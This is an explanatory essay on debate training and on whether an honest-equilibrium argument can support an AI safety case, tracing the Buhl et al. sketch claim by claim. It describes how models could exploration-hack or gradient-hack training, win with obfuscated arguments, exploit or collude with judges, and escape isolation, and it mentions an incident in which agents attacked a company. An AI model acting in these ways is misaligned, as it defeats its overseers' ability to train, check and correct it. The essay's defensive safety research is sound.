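# Using honest-equilibrium arguments in safety cases for AI systems trained by debate

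## Debate training, equilibria and safety cases

Debate training is a form of reinforcement learning in which AI players argue before a human or machine judge, whose verdict sets their rewards. Researchers design the rules so that correct answers should win. A developer who has trained a system this way might then argue that play has reached an equilibrium, a game theory term for a state in which neither player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The developer would add that the rules make this equilibrium honest, and conclude that the system is safe enough to use for a stated purpose. This form of argument, called a safety case, comes from safety engineering.

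### Work that people cannot check

Reinforcement learning works only as well as the scores it uses. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) ranked tasks by what a person can contribute to the scoring. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. There are other tasks that a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well; their example is a robot's backflip. For harder tasks still, a person can study the finished work and not know whether it is right, because a flaw may be too subtle to find. Examples include a long proof in an unfamiliar branch of mathematics and a large change to a complicated program. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes that developers now train systems for both mathematical research and autonomous software engineering.

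The volume of AI output also makes it harder to evaluate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) point out in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* that people use AI because it works faster than they do, so they can't check everything it produces. If the scores used in training are wrong, the model learns to produce whatever scores well, including work whose flaws the scorer misses. Researchers call the problem of giving accurate training feedback on such work scalable oversight. Debate is a proposed partial solution. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites measurements across four oversight games. Debate succeeded most often at a given skill gap between the overseer and the overseen system, but success became rarer in all four games as the overseen system grew stronger.

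### One debate on one question

Debate is meant to have a second strong system look for the flaw, leaving the judge a much smaller question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a pull request, a bundle of changes that a programmer asks to merge into a shared program, is correct. One model, the proposer, has written the code and claims it is correct. A second model, the critic, reviews it.

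The critic claims that a function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The proposer traces the function step by step on that input and arrives at the right value. The critic then disputes one step, a library call, claiming that the library does not behave as the proposer assumes. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the version running in production differs from the documentation. The judge can now look up the version, which is quick and requires no understanding of the pull request as a whole, and declare whichever player is right about it the winner.

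The judge has followed only one path through the code. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go. A novice can count the score at the end, and one game between strong players is evidence about whether the opening move was good. The comparison holds only if the debaters are also strong. A critic that failed to notice the version mismatch would have steered the debate to a different part of the code, and the judge might have accepted the faulty code.

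In training, the players go through many such debates. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's reward is the other's loss, and the learning algorithm adjusts the models to make winning moves more likely. Training a model against a copy of itself, or against another model that is also learning, is called self-play. This can be done without much human time. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes a setup in which the players rely on what they already know about human judgement while they argue, and people answer only the judge's queries. Irving and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict the human verdict and letting it judge most debates. They add that after training, the developer can drop the debate and just take the answer. In that case, any safety that the method provides must already be in the answering model.

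### Policies, best responses and equilibria

A *policy* is a trained model's whole way of playing, across all questions. The proposer's policy $A$ turns the question $x$ and everything that the two players have stated so far into the proposer's next statement:

$$a_i = A(x, a_1, b_1, \dots, a_{i-1}, b_{i-1})$$

The $a$'s are the proposer's statements and the $b$'s are the critic's, which come from its policy $B$. $V(A,B)$ is the proposer's average reward over the training questions when $A$ plays against $B$. Since the game is zero-sum, the critic's average reward is $-V(A,B)$.

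A *best response* is the policy that earns a player the most against a fixed opponent. The policy $A^*$ is a best response to $B$ if, for every policy $A'$ open to the proposer,

$$V(A^*,B) \ge V(A',B)$$

The phrase "open to the proposer" might cover, for example, only language models of a certain architecture and size, in which case a larger model could do even better.

An *equilibrium* is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. For all alternatives $A'$ and $B'$,

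$$V(A',B) \le V(A,B) \le V(A,B')$$

The left-hand inequality means that the proposer cannot raise its reward, and the right-hand one that the critic cannot push the proposer's reward lower. In an *approximate equilibrium* each player could still gain something, but no more than a small amount $\alpha$:

$$V(A',B) - \alpha \le V(A,B) \le V(A,B') + \alpha$$

A player's gap is the most that player could gain by switching policies. The pair's exploitability is the sum of the two gaps, and it is zero exactly when the pair is at equilibrium. In a variant called the Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a policy and the other then responds to it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state their equilibrium result for this variant.

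Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) stress in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that equilibrium concerns policies, not the moves in a single debate. A critic may lose a debate it could have won, and the pair may still be at equilibrium, provided that no other policy would do better on average. A small average loss can also hide a consistent failure on rare inputs. Suppose that rewards run from −1 to 1, and that the critic always misses a kind of bug found in one pull request out of a hundred. A critic that caught the bug would turn those losses into wins and gain 0.02 on average. If neither player could gain more than that by changing policy, the pair is an approximate equilibrium with $\alpha = 0.02$, even though the critic misses every bug of this kind.

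### What makes an equilibrium honest

None of these definitions involves truth. An *honest equilibrium* is one in which the proposer's answers are correct, except perhaps in a small stated share of cases. Buhl and colleagues likewise define honesty as outputting correct answers. This is less demanding than the everyday sense of honesty, since a model that gives correct answers only because they win debates would satisfy it.

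Whether a game has honest equilibria depends on its rules and its judge. Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they show how rules can make this true with a game about counting primes. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below one million. The proposer has to give the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together fix the count for the upper half. If the total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and the critic names that half. The proposer then splits that half in the same way. After about twenty rounds, the players disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. A proposer that starts from a false total loses to a critic that always names a half with a false count, so its best response to that critic is to give the true total.

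But the critic has to know which half contains the error. It may not know this if the claim is instead "this very large number has no factors" and the number is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows both players that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest proposer can divide the possible factors into intervals and assert, for each one, that it contains no factor. The critic knows that one of these assertions is false but cannot tell which. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to deal with it. In that protocol, a prover breaks a claim into subclaims and an estimator assigns them probabilities. The prover must then point to a probability that is wrong and state whether it is too high or too low. An estimator that suspects a flaw somewhere can therefore lower its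 probabilities without locating the flaw. However, the protocol also rejects some correct arguments, those whose conclusion would flip if the probabilities of the subclaims shifted slightly.

A bad judge can undermine debate as thoroughly as obfuscation can. If the judge will believe a certain falsehood whatever the critic replies, the proposer's best response is to assert it, and perfect training would teach the proposer to do so.

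Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a protocol as successful if the proposer answers almost all questions correctly in *every* equilibrium of the game. If a game had both an honest and a dishonest equilibrium, a developer could prove that training had reached an equilibrium and still not know whether the proposer was honest.

### Two claims in the 2018 proposal

Irving and colleagues hypothesised that optimal play in the debate game "produces honest, aligned information far beyond the capabilities of the human judge". They expected self-play training to approximate optimal play, citing its success in Go, chess, shogi and the video game Dota 2. The first claim is about what the game rewards and the second is about what training produces, and either could be true without the other. Training might produce dishonest play in a game that rewards honesty, or it might find optimal play in a game whose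 judge rewards falsehood.

The support for the claim about the game was mainly theoretical. Irving and colleagues proved that, assuming optimal players, a judge capable only of quick checks can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though possibly over an enormous amount of time.

The one experiment in "AI safety via debate" also comes close to assuming optimal play. Two players saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels of it to a judge that saw nothing else. One player argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. Given six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. When the players picked the six pixels and the liar had to commit to its lie beforehand, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. This is decent evidence that honesty was the better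 strategy in that game. However, the players were search programs that ran 10,000 trial continuations before each move, with full access to the judge. Nobody trained a debater, so the result leaves open whether a learning system would have found the honest policy.

In their 2018 paper, Irving and colleagues pointed to the record of self-play in other games as a reason for hope about training, but they knew of no theory that explains why self-play should converge stably on optimal play. They described a cycle that could prevent it. Once both players learn to be honest, they have no lies to catch and forget how to catch them. One player then goes back to lying and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes helps, but it isn't guaranteed to. They also accepted that no practical system will play optimally, so behaviour near the optimum is what matters, and they called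 the hope for honesty there "far from a solid argument".

Later theory has mostly strengthened the claim about the game. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, for instance, gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, with guarantees under a stronger notion of equilibrium. But when Brown-Cohen and colleagues discuss practical consequences, they assume training methods that converge to equilibrium. Improving these theorems cannot show that a particular training run converged.

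Experiments with debate training are recent, and their results are mixed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports that accuracy held up under debate training but collapsed under ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Accuracy under debate training still levelled off below what training on verifiable answers achieves. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) lists judge exploitation, in which debaters win through the judge's errors, as an open problem. For a developer who wants to rely on an honest equilibrium, the question is whether training reaches it.

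### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated deployment. The United Kingdom formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and the car industry, healthcare and high-rise building safety have since adopted them. The argument has to be about an outcome, so "We tested the system with the best available methods" is not enough, because it only describes a process. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says the developer should also explain why the test results show that the system is safe enough, and under what conditions that conclusion holds.

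A safety case breaks one broad claim into narrower ones until each rests on evidence, such as a test result, a proof or a calculation. A reviewer looks for defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine a step of the case if true.

*Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) gives the example of a keypad on a medical device. The manufacturer claims that nobody will misread the markings on the keys, and its evidence is a design review that found no ambiguities and a set of usage logs that show no errors. But the reviewers may have looked at an older design, and the trials may have been too few to bring out the confusing situation or may have involved atypical users. The manufacturer can remove the doubt about the design by checking which version the reviewers saw, and the doubts about the trials by running more of them with other people. In the worked example,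 four of six defeaters (reasons for doubt) are eliminated. The two that remain are that the users were atypical and that the conditions of use were atypical. Goodenough and colleagues measure confidence by this tally and focus mostly on the doubts that remain. In their view, another successful test adds confidence only if it removes a reason for doubt.

The same reasoning applies to debate training, where a developer might claim that training has reached an equilibrium and cite as evidence that rewards have stopped rising. The reward record could be accurate and the claim still false, because the model might have avoided some high-reward strategies so that training would not reinforce them, a behaviour called exploration hacking. Goodenough and colleagues would class this as an undercutting defeater, meaning that the conclusion no longer follows from the evidence even though the evidence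 is accurate. It is also one of the main defeaters that Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, had to address in their sketch of a safety case for a system trained by debate.

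## How the argument runs, claim by claim

In May 2025, Buhl and colleagues published the fullest version so far of an honest-equilibrium argument. They call it a sketch because much of the evidence does not exist yet. They list what a developer would have to show and name the evidence where they can, leaving blanks where they cannot. Earlier sketches, which some of the same researchers helped write, argued that a system was too weak to do serious harm, or that containment and monitoring would stop it. Buhl and colleagues assume that the system could do serious harm and argue that it would not do so of its own accord. They say theirs is also the first sketch whose central evidence is theory about a training method, whereas earlier ones relied on test results.

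### A research agent in an offline datacentre

The imagined system is a language model slightly better than people at AI research, which an AI company uses for its own work. Each of its tasks would take a person 5 to 15 days, not counting the time experiments take to run. One example is working out how a program that lets a model operate a computer should cache the model's context. Buhl and colleagues exclude questions that depend on value judgements. They concentrate on the danger of sabotage. The system might fake data, run misleading experiments or leave bugs in its code, and the company would then build on false results.

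The company runs two copies of the model. One copy discusses ideas with researchers and helps them plan, but it cannot run code. The other copy, the agent, works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Researchers send it a question and give it free use of the machines for a fixed period, perhaps twelve hours. In that time it does one to two weeks of human work. It sends back something like a research paper, and the researchers then reset the datacentre.

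Buhl and colleagues argue only that the agent is safe. The copy that talks to staff would need a separate argument, because it could manipulate or blackmail them. The company would also have to show that running both copies adds no risk, such as covert coordination between them.

The confinement matters because debate training can at best limit how often the agent is wrong, and only if the model does not deliberately underperform in training. Such a limit is reassuring in what Buhl and colleagues call a low-stakes deployment, where a few errors cannot do much damage, but much less so where a single wrong action could cause a catastrophe.

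### Four claims in a chain

A developer using this argument has to defend four claims:

1. Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. In every approximate global equilibrium, the agent is wrong in at most a share $\varepsilon'$ of cases.
3. During deployment, the share of wrong answers does not rise past a somewhat higher limit, $\varepsilon$.
4. An agent that is wrong no more often than $\varepsilon$ cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

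In a global equilibrium, no player can do better by switching to any other policy, while a local equilibrium rules out only gains from small changes to the current policy.

The first two claims together give the error rate at the end of training. Let $E$ be the set of approximate global equilibria, $\pi$ the pair of policies that training produced, and $\mathrm{err}(\pi)$ the share of cases in which that pair's answers are wrong. Then

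$$\pi \in E \ \text{ and } \ \mathrm{err}(\pi') \le \varepsilon' \text{ for every } \pi' \in E \quad \Longrightarrow \quad \mathrm{err}(\pi) \le \varepsilon'$$

The logic is sound, so a reviewer can concentrate on the two premises, including whether "approximate" means the same in both. Suppose a theorem covers only pairs whose exploitability is below 0.01, but the developer's measurements show only that the trained pair's is below 0.05. The theorem may then not cover the trained pair, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

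The remaining two claims extend the argument about the error rate from training to deployment. Buhl and colleagues support them by continuing to train the agent on the work it does in deployment, and by estimating how many bad actions successful sabotage would require.

Buhl and colleagues set this out as a diagram in a standard notation called claims, arguments, evidence, with defeaters attached to the steps they threaten. For simplicity, they treat every claim as either true or false. They say that a real safety case should preferably use probabilities, and the length of the chain would then matter. The claim about training alone depends on five narrower claims. A developer who gave each of the five a 90% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it were true, would have only a 59% chance that all five were true.

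### Has training reached an equilibrium?

Buhl and colleagues divide the claim about training into three parts: that an efficient pair of policies exists at equilibrium, that training has converged to a local equilibrium, and that this local equilibrium is also an approximate global one.

**An efficient pair exists.** Irving and colleagues assumed players with unlimited computing power in their original results. With such players and a rule that lets one debater cross-examine the other, debate can settle any question in NEXP, a class of problems at least as large as PSPACE. Real models have limited computing power, so a developer can't use an equilibrium that only an unlimited player could reach. Buhl and colleagues therefore ask for a proof that some pair of policies is at equilibrium and that its estimator needs at most a polynomial factor more computing power than its prover. That factor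 may grow as a fixed power of the size of the problem, but not exponentially.

This is the part of the claim about training that mathematics could settle outright. But a polynomial factor can be very large. If it were the cube of the number of subclaims, the estimator would need a million times as much compute as the prover for an argument with 100 subclaims. Buhl and colleagues also list as an open question whether polynomial-time algorithms can construct the debaters for prover-estimator debate. Even a proof that a suitable pair of debaters exists would not show that training can find it.

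**Training has converged locally.** The evidence for this claim is that further training brings diminishing returns and the outputs look at least roughly reasonable. A developer could collect this evidence today, but it supports only a modest conclusion.

The critic from the pull-request example might never ask which version of a library is running in production. To win debates by asking, it would have to raise the question, know where to look and press the point. A small step, such as mentioning versions and then dropping the subject, wins no extra debates, so training does not reinforce it. Rewards level off and the reviews look sensible. The pair is at a local equilibrium, but not a global one if a critic that did ask would win many more debates.

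**The local equilibrium is also a global one.** Most of the difficulty lies here, and Buhl and colleagues take it in three steps.

Buhl and colleagues first need to show that the developer's actual training method could find a global equilibrium in a realistic amount of time. Their evidence is that algorithms can compute the equilibria of tabular Stackelberg games in time proportional to the size of the game. In a tabular game, every possible situation and move can be listed in a table. They call this evidence weak because debate is not tabular.

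A rough calculation shows how weak the result for tabular games is. A language model builds text from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000 word fragments, so there are about $10^{470}$ possible statements 100 fragments long. An algorithm whose running time is proportional to a table of that size would never finish. Debate training uses stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model in the direction that seems to raise its reward. The result for tabular games does not establish whether that method reaches equilibrium in a reasonable time.

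Buhl and colleagues also give a reason why debate in particular might be slow to solve. Models learn a lot from seeing many examples, much as a mechanic learns to recognise a failing engine by its sound. To use this knowledge in a debate, a model has to turn it into a step-by-step argument, which might need an enormous number of steps. Buhl and colleagues hope future theory will connect prover-estimator debate, or a better protocol, to realistic training methods.

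Even if training can reach the equilibrium, it might settle somewhere else. Buhl and colleagues claim that the main way this could happen is exploration hacking, but they call this claim "mostly a hunch" and leave its evidence box blank.

Buhl and colleagues list two other explanations as defeaters. One is that gradient descent gets stuck in a local minimum, where every small change makes the policy worse even though a much better one exists. The critic that never asks about versions would be an example. They have no good evidence against this, though they think learning theory might eventually provide some. The other is gradient hacking, in which a model uses knowledge of its own training process to steer how training changes it. They set this aside because they assume the system is not extremely superhuman and so could not do it. Gradient hacking would also threaten the previous step, they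 note, since a model that could steer its own training might keep it from ever reaching equilibrium. A reviewer would reasonably ask for tests of whether the model has this ability.

The last step is to rule out exploration hacking. Suppose the critic can ask about library versions but avoids doing so in training. The rewards and transcripts could look the same as if it had never learned to ask. Buhl and colleagues therefore require an exploration guarantee, which is evidence that the model is not passing up substantial reward from strategies it has not tried. They have several early ideas for obtaining one, including training one player further while the other stays fixed. But they do not currently know how to get a robust guarantee, and they call this a major gap.

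How much the blank box matters depends on how strong the guarantee is. If it showed that no untried strategy would earn substantially more, regardless of why it was untried, it would rule out honest local minima as well as deliberate avoidance, and the hunch about exploration hacking would hardly be necessary. If it showed only that the model was not deliberately avoiding anything, the argument would still need evidence that training had not got stuck in a local minimum. Buhl and colleagues describe the stronger guarantee, as evidence that the system has exhausted its high-reward options. Some of their early ideas are narrower, such as studying whether deliberate avoidance is a likely failure for the model in question.

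They give a good reason for this approach. To rule out scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own goals, a developer would first have to define it precisely, and nobody has a satisfactory definition. Whether a model is passing up reward is a better-defined question, but the answer is useful only if the reward is mostly right. If the judge is easy to fool, a model that explores thoroughly will find more ways to fool it. So the claim about training is of little use until the developer has also defended the claim about the game.

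### Is the equilibrium honest?

Developers use debate because people can't check the answers themselves, so to show that the game rewards correct answers, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an ideal procedure, which they call $M$. $M$ would construct every possible argument and counterargument at every stage and ask a judge, or a simulation of one, to rule on every path. They hypothesise that $M$ would give correct answers to questions of the kind they consider.

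Running $M$ would take too much computation to be practical. If the players reviewing a pull request had ten plausible things to say at each of six turns, there would be a million paths, and a single debate follows one of them. As in the comparison with Go, the result between strong players is evidence about the result $M$ would have given.

The developer then has to establish two things. The first is that the answers given at equilibrium match those of $M$. Training reaches only an approximate equilibrium, so the answers are compared with those of a slightly perturbed version of $M$. Obfuscated arguments are the main threat, because one may succeed in a single debate even though $M$ would expose it by examining every part. Buhl and colleagues want a proof that the protocol avoids this. They had in mind prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published later that year.

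The other thing to establish is that $M$ would be right about most questions, even when slightly perturbed. This could fail in several ways:

- **Some truths are hard to argue for.** An experienced researcher's sense of which project will work may not break down into steps that a judge can follow. In this case debate is less useful, though not necessarily unsafe.
- **Some falsehoods are easy to argue for.** A debater might give the same word one meaning in one subclaim and another meaning in the next. A judge who sees a single subclaim has no way of noticing. Cross-examination would catch the inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate does not include it.
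- **The judge may be wrong in a consistent direction.** Random mistakes should even out over many debates, but training can exploit a bias. In mathematics, a developer can compare people's verdicts with known answers, though people might do worse on questions whose answers nobody can check.
- **The simulated judge may misrepresent human judgement.** It might even do so deliberately, perhaps in collusion with the system in training. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether the judge model is capable of such deception, but they doubt that this argument will work for very capable judges.
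- **A small change in the probabilities may flip the answer.** Buhl and colleagues call the absence of this problem stability, and they leave its evidence box blank. In prover-estimator debate, its failure costs the developer some useful answers but does not produce false ones.

They expect good human judgement to be one of the hardest parts of the case to secure. They also need a side-claim that $M$ could fail only in these ways, and they propose to support it by making enough attempts to find others.

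### The authors' verdict

Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can currently make a strong argument for a system's alignment in this way. They conclude that "much better techniques are needed" before developers can rely on such arguments. But they think steady progress is possible, and present the sketch mainly as a guide to which research would help.

The open questions are as much about training as about theory. Buhl and colleagues want experiments to establish, among other things, whether debate training reliably reaches equilibrium at all. Most of the experiments they knew of used the same set of reading-comprehension questions, QuALITY, and simple debates that split a question into few levels of subquestions. These experiments provide little evidence about the long, many-layered arguments that a research agent would have to win.

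Buhl and colleagues suggest combining the equilibrium argument with independent evidence. A developer might add tests that tempt the model to misbehave when it appears to be unobserved, or studies of what happens inside the model. Several imperfect arguments could together make a decent safety case, but only if they did not share the same weakness. A model able to hold back in training without detection might also recognise a test and behave well in it, and then both pieces of evidence would fail.

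### What developers rely on now

Buhl and colleagues call their kind of argument an asymptotic guarantee, because it infers good behaviour from what happens as training approaches its best possible result. They note that Shah and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind call it an "incentives" argument. Google DeepMind had committed by early 2025 to producing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to producing similar documents.

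Developers' published work on safety cases is still at an early stage, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* calls the whole debate about them "nascent". When Anthropic published sketches in 2024, it stressed that they were not full safety cases, which could run to hundreds of pages. It thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably out of reach. Its stated ideal was a clear argument that people can check and that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

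In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed making structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines apply to training, not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

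The technical work covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. For alignment, OpenAI wants AI agents and people to review the training tasks and repair those in which a model can earn reward by cheating. Developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested. For containment, developers should attack their own isolated test environments, using partly trained versions of the model, and keep tamper-proof records of the model's actions. For monitoring, a live system should check for known kinds of misbehaviour and automatically pause the run if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time.

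Like the claim about the game, repairing the training tasks concerns what the reward encourages. The guidelines have no counterpart to the claim about training. Neither *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"), by Bu Shuqing, nor *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, lists any requirement to show that training found the best-rewarded policy, or that a stronger opponent could not beat the model.

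The review process does resemble the search for defeaters. As Bu describes it, someone who did not work on the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, later undermines the case, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

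Mowshowitz, a regular critic of AI developers, thinks this would be a great improvement on current practice if OpenAI carried it out in full, but he doesn't think it would be a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. He also worries about the habit of enumerating risks, and the same worry applies to the blank box in the 2025 sketch. Buhl and colleagues treat exploration hacking as the main obstacle, which assumes that the other ways training can go wrong matter less. A developer would need evidence for that assumption.

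By November 2026, OpenAI had added safety cases to its process and required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. But OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" while a model is in the research phase. It relies heavily on isolation instead. Training runs have no live internet access, and OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out to find gaps. It also monitors its frontier models in most settings, because its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July showed that isolation alone was not enough.

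An equilibrium argument would have to replace some of this reliance on isolation. OpenAI says that alignment becomes more important as a model moves out of research and its access widens, so a sound argument from training would be most valuable at that stage. For now, OpenAI bases its confidence on evaluations and observed behaviour. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a case in which staff were trying out a model built for long tasks when it failed in ways that the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

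That is sensible engineering, but tests built from past failures may miss new kinds of failure. An honest-equilibrium argument is appealing because it would limit errors that nobody has yet seen. OpenAI's *Safety Systems* describes the safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model, in similarly practical terms, mentioning stronger safeguards against misalignment and misuse, and expanded monitoring.

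OpenAI and these observers describe a practice at OpenAI that relies on containment, monitoring and evaluations and includes no equilibrium claim. Other developers' system cards and risk reports might include one, but the argument has known gaps, so it is unlikely that any developer could defend such a claim at present.

The closest thing to an incentives argument in current practice is an outside assessment of OpenAI. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, is placing a team of six inside the company for four months. The team will examine four claims, the first of which is "Training did not incentivize subversion", where subversion means working covertly against the developer's intentions. For the first stage, OpenAI will give Apollo access to unreleased models,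 versions saved during training, relevant training data and records of interventions in training.

Confirming this claim would show less than an honest-equilibrium argument requires. Training that does not reward subversion may not penalise it either, so a model could keep a harmful tendency it acquired earlier. A developer relying on an honest equilibrium needs the reward to favour honesty over every alternative, and needs training to have come close to maximising that reward. Apollo's other claims partly fill this gap because they cover how models behave in strong tests and in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind subversion. Apollo plans to publish a report on training incentives that includes the questions it could not assess, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence.

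## Stating the equilibrium claim so that it can be tested

Before gathering evidence, a developer has to decide what it should show. Showing that an honest equilibrium exists is not enough if training could converge to a dishonest one instead.

### Which equilibria the claim must cover

In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the proposer the same average reward. Honest and dishonest equilibria can therefore coexist only if lying does not lower the proposer's average reward. Suppose some question has a wrong answer that no available critic can refute. A proposer that gives this answer wins as often as one that gives the right answer, so training does not reward either answer more than the other.

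Small costs are a problem too, because training only gets close to an equilibrium. Let $v$ be the highest average reward that a proposer can guarantee itself whatever the critic does. If $(A,B)$ is an approximate equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than $\alpha$, then

$$\min_{B'} V(A,B') \ \ge\ V(A,B)-\alpha \ \ge\ v-2\alpha$$

The first inequality holds because the critic could gain at most $\alpha$ by switching. The second holds because some proposer would earn at least $v$ against $B$, and $A$ earns at most $\alpha$ less than that. So a lying policy can be part of an approximate equilibrium only if lying lowers its reward against the toughest critic by $2\alpha$ or less. To exclude such policies, the game's designers have to prove that frequent wrong answers always lower this reward by more than $2\alpha$.

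This is why the second claim in the chain that Buhl and colleagues set out covers every approximate equilibrium. Written out in full, together with the claim about training, it might read:

> On questions drawn from this distribution, and with this judge, no other proposer in the class $\mathcal{A}$ or critic in the class $\mathcal{B}$ would earn over $\alpha$ more than its trained counterpart. In every pair of policies that meets this condition, the proposer answers at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the questions incorrectly.

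The condition is about whole policies, so individual transcripts do little to support or refute it. To refute it, a reviewer would have to find an alternative policy whose average reward across all the questions is more than $\alpha$ higher.

The classes $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ determine whether the claim is local or global. If they contain only models a few training steps away from the current ones, the claim is local, and flat rewards are fair evidence for it. If they contain every model of a given size, the claim is global, and the developer needs either a theorem or a search that starts away from the current models, such as training a new critic from scratch against the frozen proposer.

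### Three kinds of equilibrium

Theorems about debate use different notions of equilibrium, and a developer who cites a theorem has to measure what its notion requires. The basic equilibrium defined earlier is a Nash equilibrium.

| Kind of equilibrium | What it requires | What the developer has to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nash | Neither player can gain much while the other stays fixed | The proposer's gap against the trained critic, and the critic's gap against the trained proposer |
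| Leader-follower (Stackelberg) | The follower responds almost optimally to any policy the leader adopts, and the leader cannot gain much once the follower has responded | The follower's gap against the trained leader, and the reward of alternative leaders after a new follower has trained against each |
| Dominant strategy | Each player's policy does at least as well as any other, whatever the opponent does | How close each trained policy comes to the dominant one |

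The leader-follower version takes the most work to test directly. An alternative prover might beat the frozen estimator with a trick that a retrained estimator would detect, so testing against the frozen one could understate how good the original prover is. To compare alternative provers fairly, a developer would have to train a separate estimator for each.

### What the theorem on prover-estimator debate requires

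In prover-estimator debate, the prover first answers a yes-or-no question and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward if the estimator's probability favours its answer. The debate then goes through up to $d$ levels of subclaims, and each round has the same steps:

1. The prover states whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
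2. The prover breaks the claim into $q$ subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A trusted random draw from those probabilities settles the subclaims provisionally, and an agreed rule combines them into a verdict on the current claim.
5. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round.

With the levels numbered down from $d$ to 0, the prover's reward at level $k$ is

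$$r_k = \rho^{-k}\, s_k\,(z_k - p_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the estimator's earlier probability for the claim, $z_k$ is the verdict (1 for true, 0 for false), and $s_k$ is 1 if the prover called the probability too low, −1 if too high, and 0 otherwise. At level 0 the judge supplies the verdict. Suppose the estimator gave a pull request a 50% chance of being correct, but its probabilities for the individual tests imply 80%. A prover that said "too low" earns 0.3 on average, times the weight for that round. The weights grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round so that an honest prover that eventually exposes the estimator's error recovers whatever it lost earlier.

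These rules remove the prover's incentive to obfuscate. Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player can tell which. The estimator can state that exactly one is false and give each a 10% chance of being false. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same in the next round, the estimator is off by at most 0.01.

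Brown-Cohen and colleagues turn this into a theorem about every approximate equilibrium in which the prover leads and the estimator follows. If neither player can gain as much as $\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$, the prover answers more than a fraction $1-5\varepsilon$ of the questions correctly. The theorem has three main assumptions.

The first is stability, which the number $\rho$ measures. A breakdown is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\delta$, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most $\rho\delta$. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the claim is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the claim, so $\rho$ is 4. A proof with 100 steps has a $\rho$ of 100 because one wrong step breaks it.

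The second assumption is that a single prover policy can correctly answer every subclaim that arises. The third is that the estimator has enough computing power, meaning that it may call the prover's own policy enough times. The sufficient number of calls is proportional to $q\,2^{3q}d^2/\eta^2$ and to the length of the question, where $\eta=\varepsilon/\rho^{d+1}$.

These conditions are strict even in a small example. With $\rho=4$, three levels and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the theorem would guarantee an error rate below 5%, but the possible gain must be below 0.01/256, or about 0.00004, while an honest prover earns about 0.004. Stability and provability may each fail on at most one question in 25,600. The factor $1/\eta^2$ is about 650 million. This is an upper bound, and a good estimator may need far less, but a developer who trained two copies of one model with equal computing power could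 not simply cite the theorem.

The proof shows only that a good estimator exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct one by repeatedly correcting its probabilities wherever the prover could distinguish them from the truth. Each correction requires the true answers, and they note that nobody could run this procedure. The procedure also needs the prover's policy to be fixed beforehand, which is why the theorem uses a leader and a follower.

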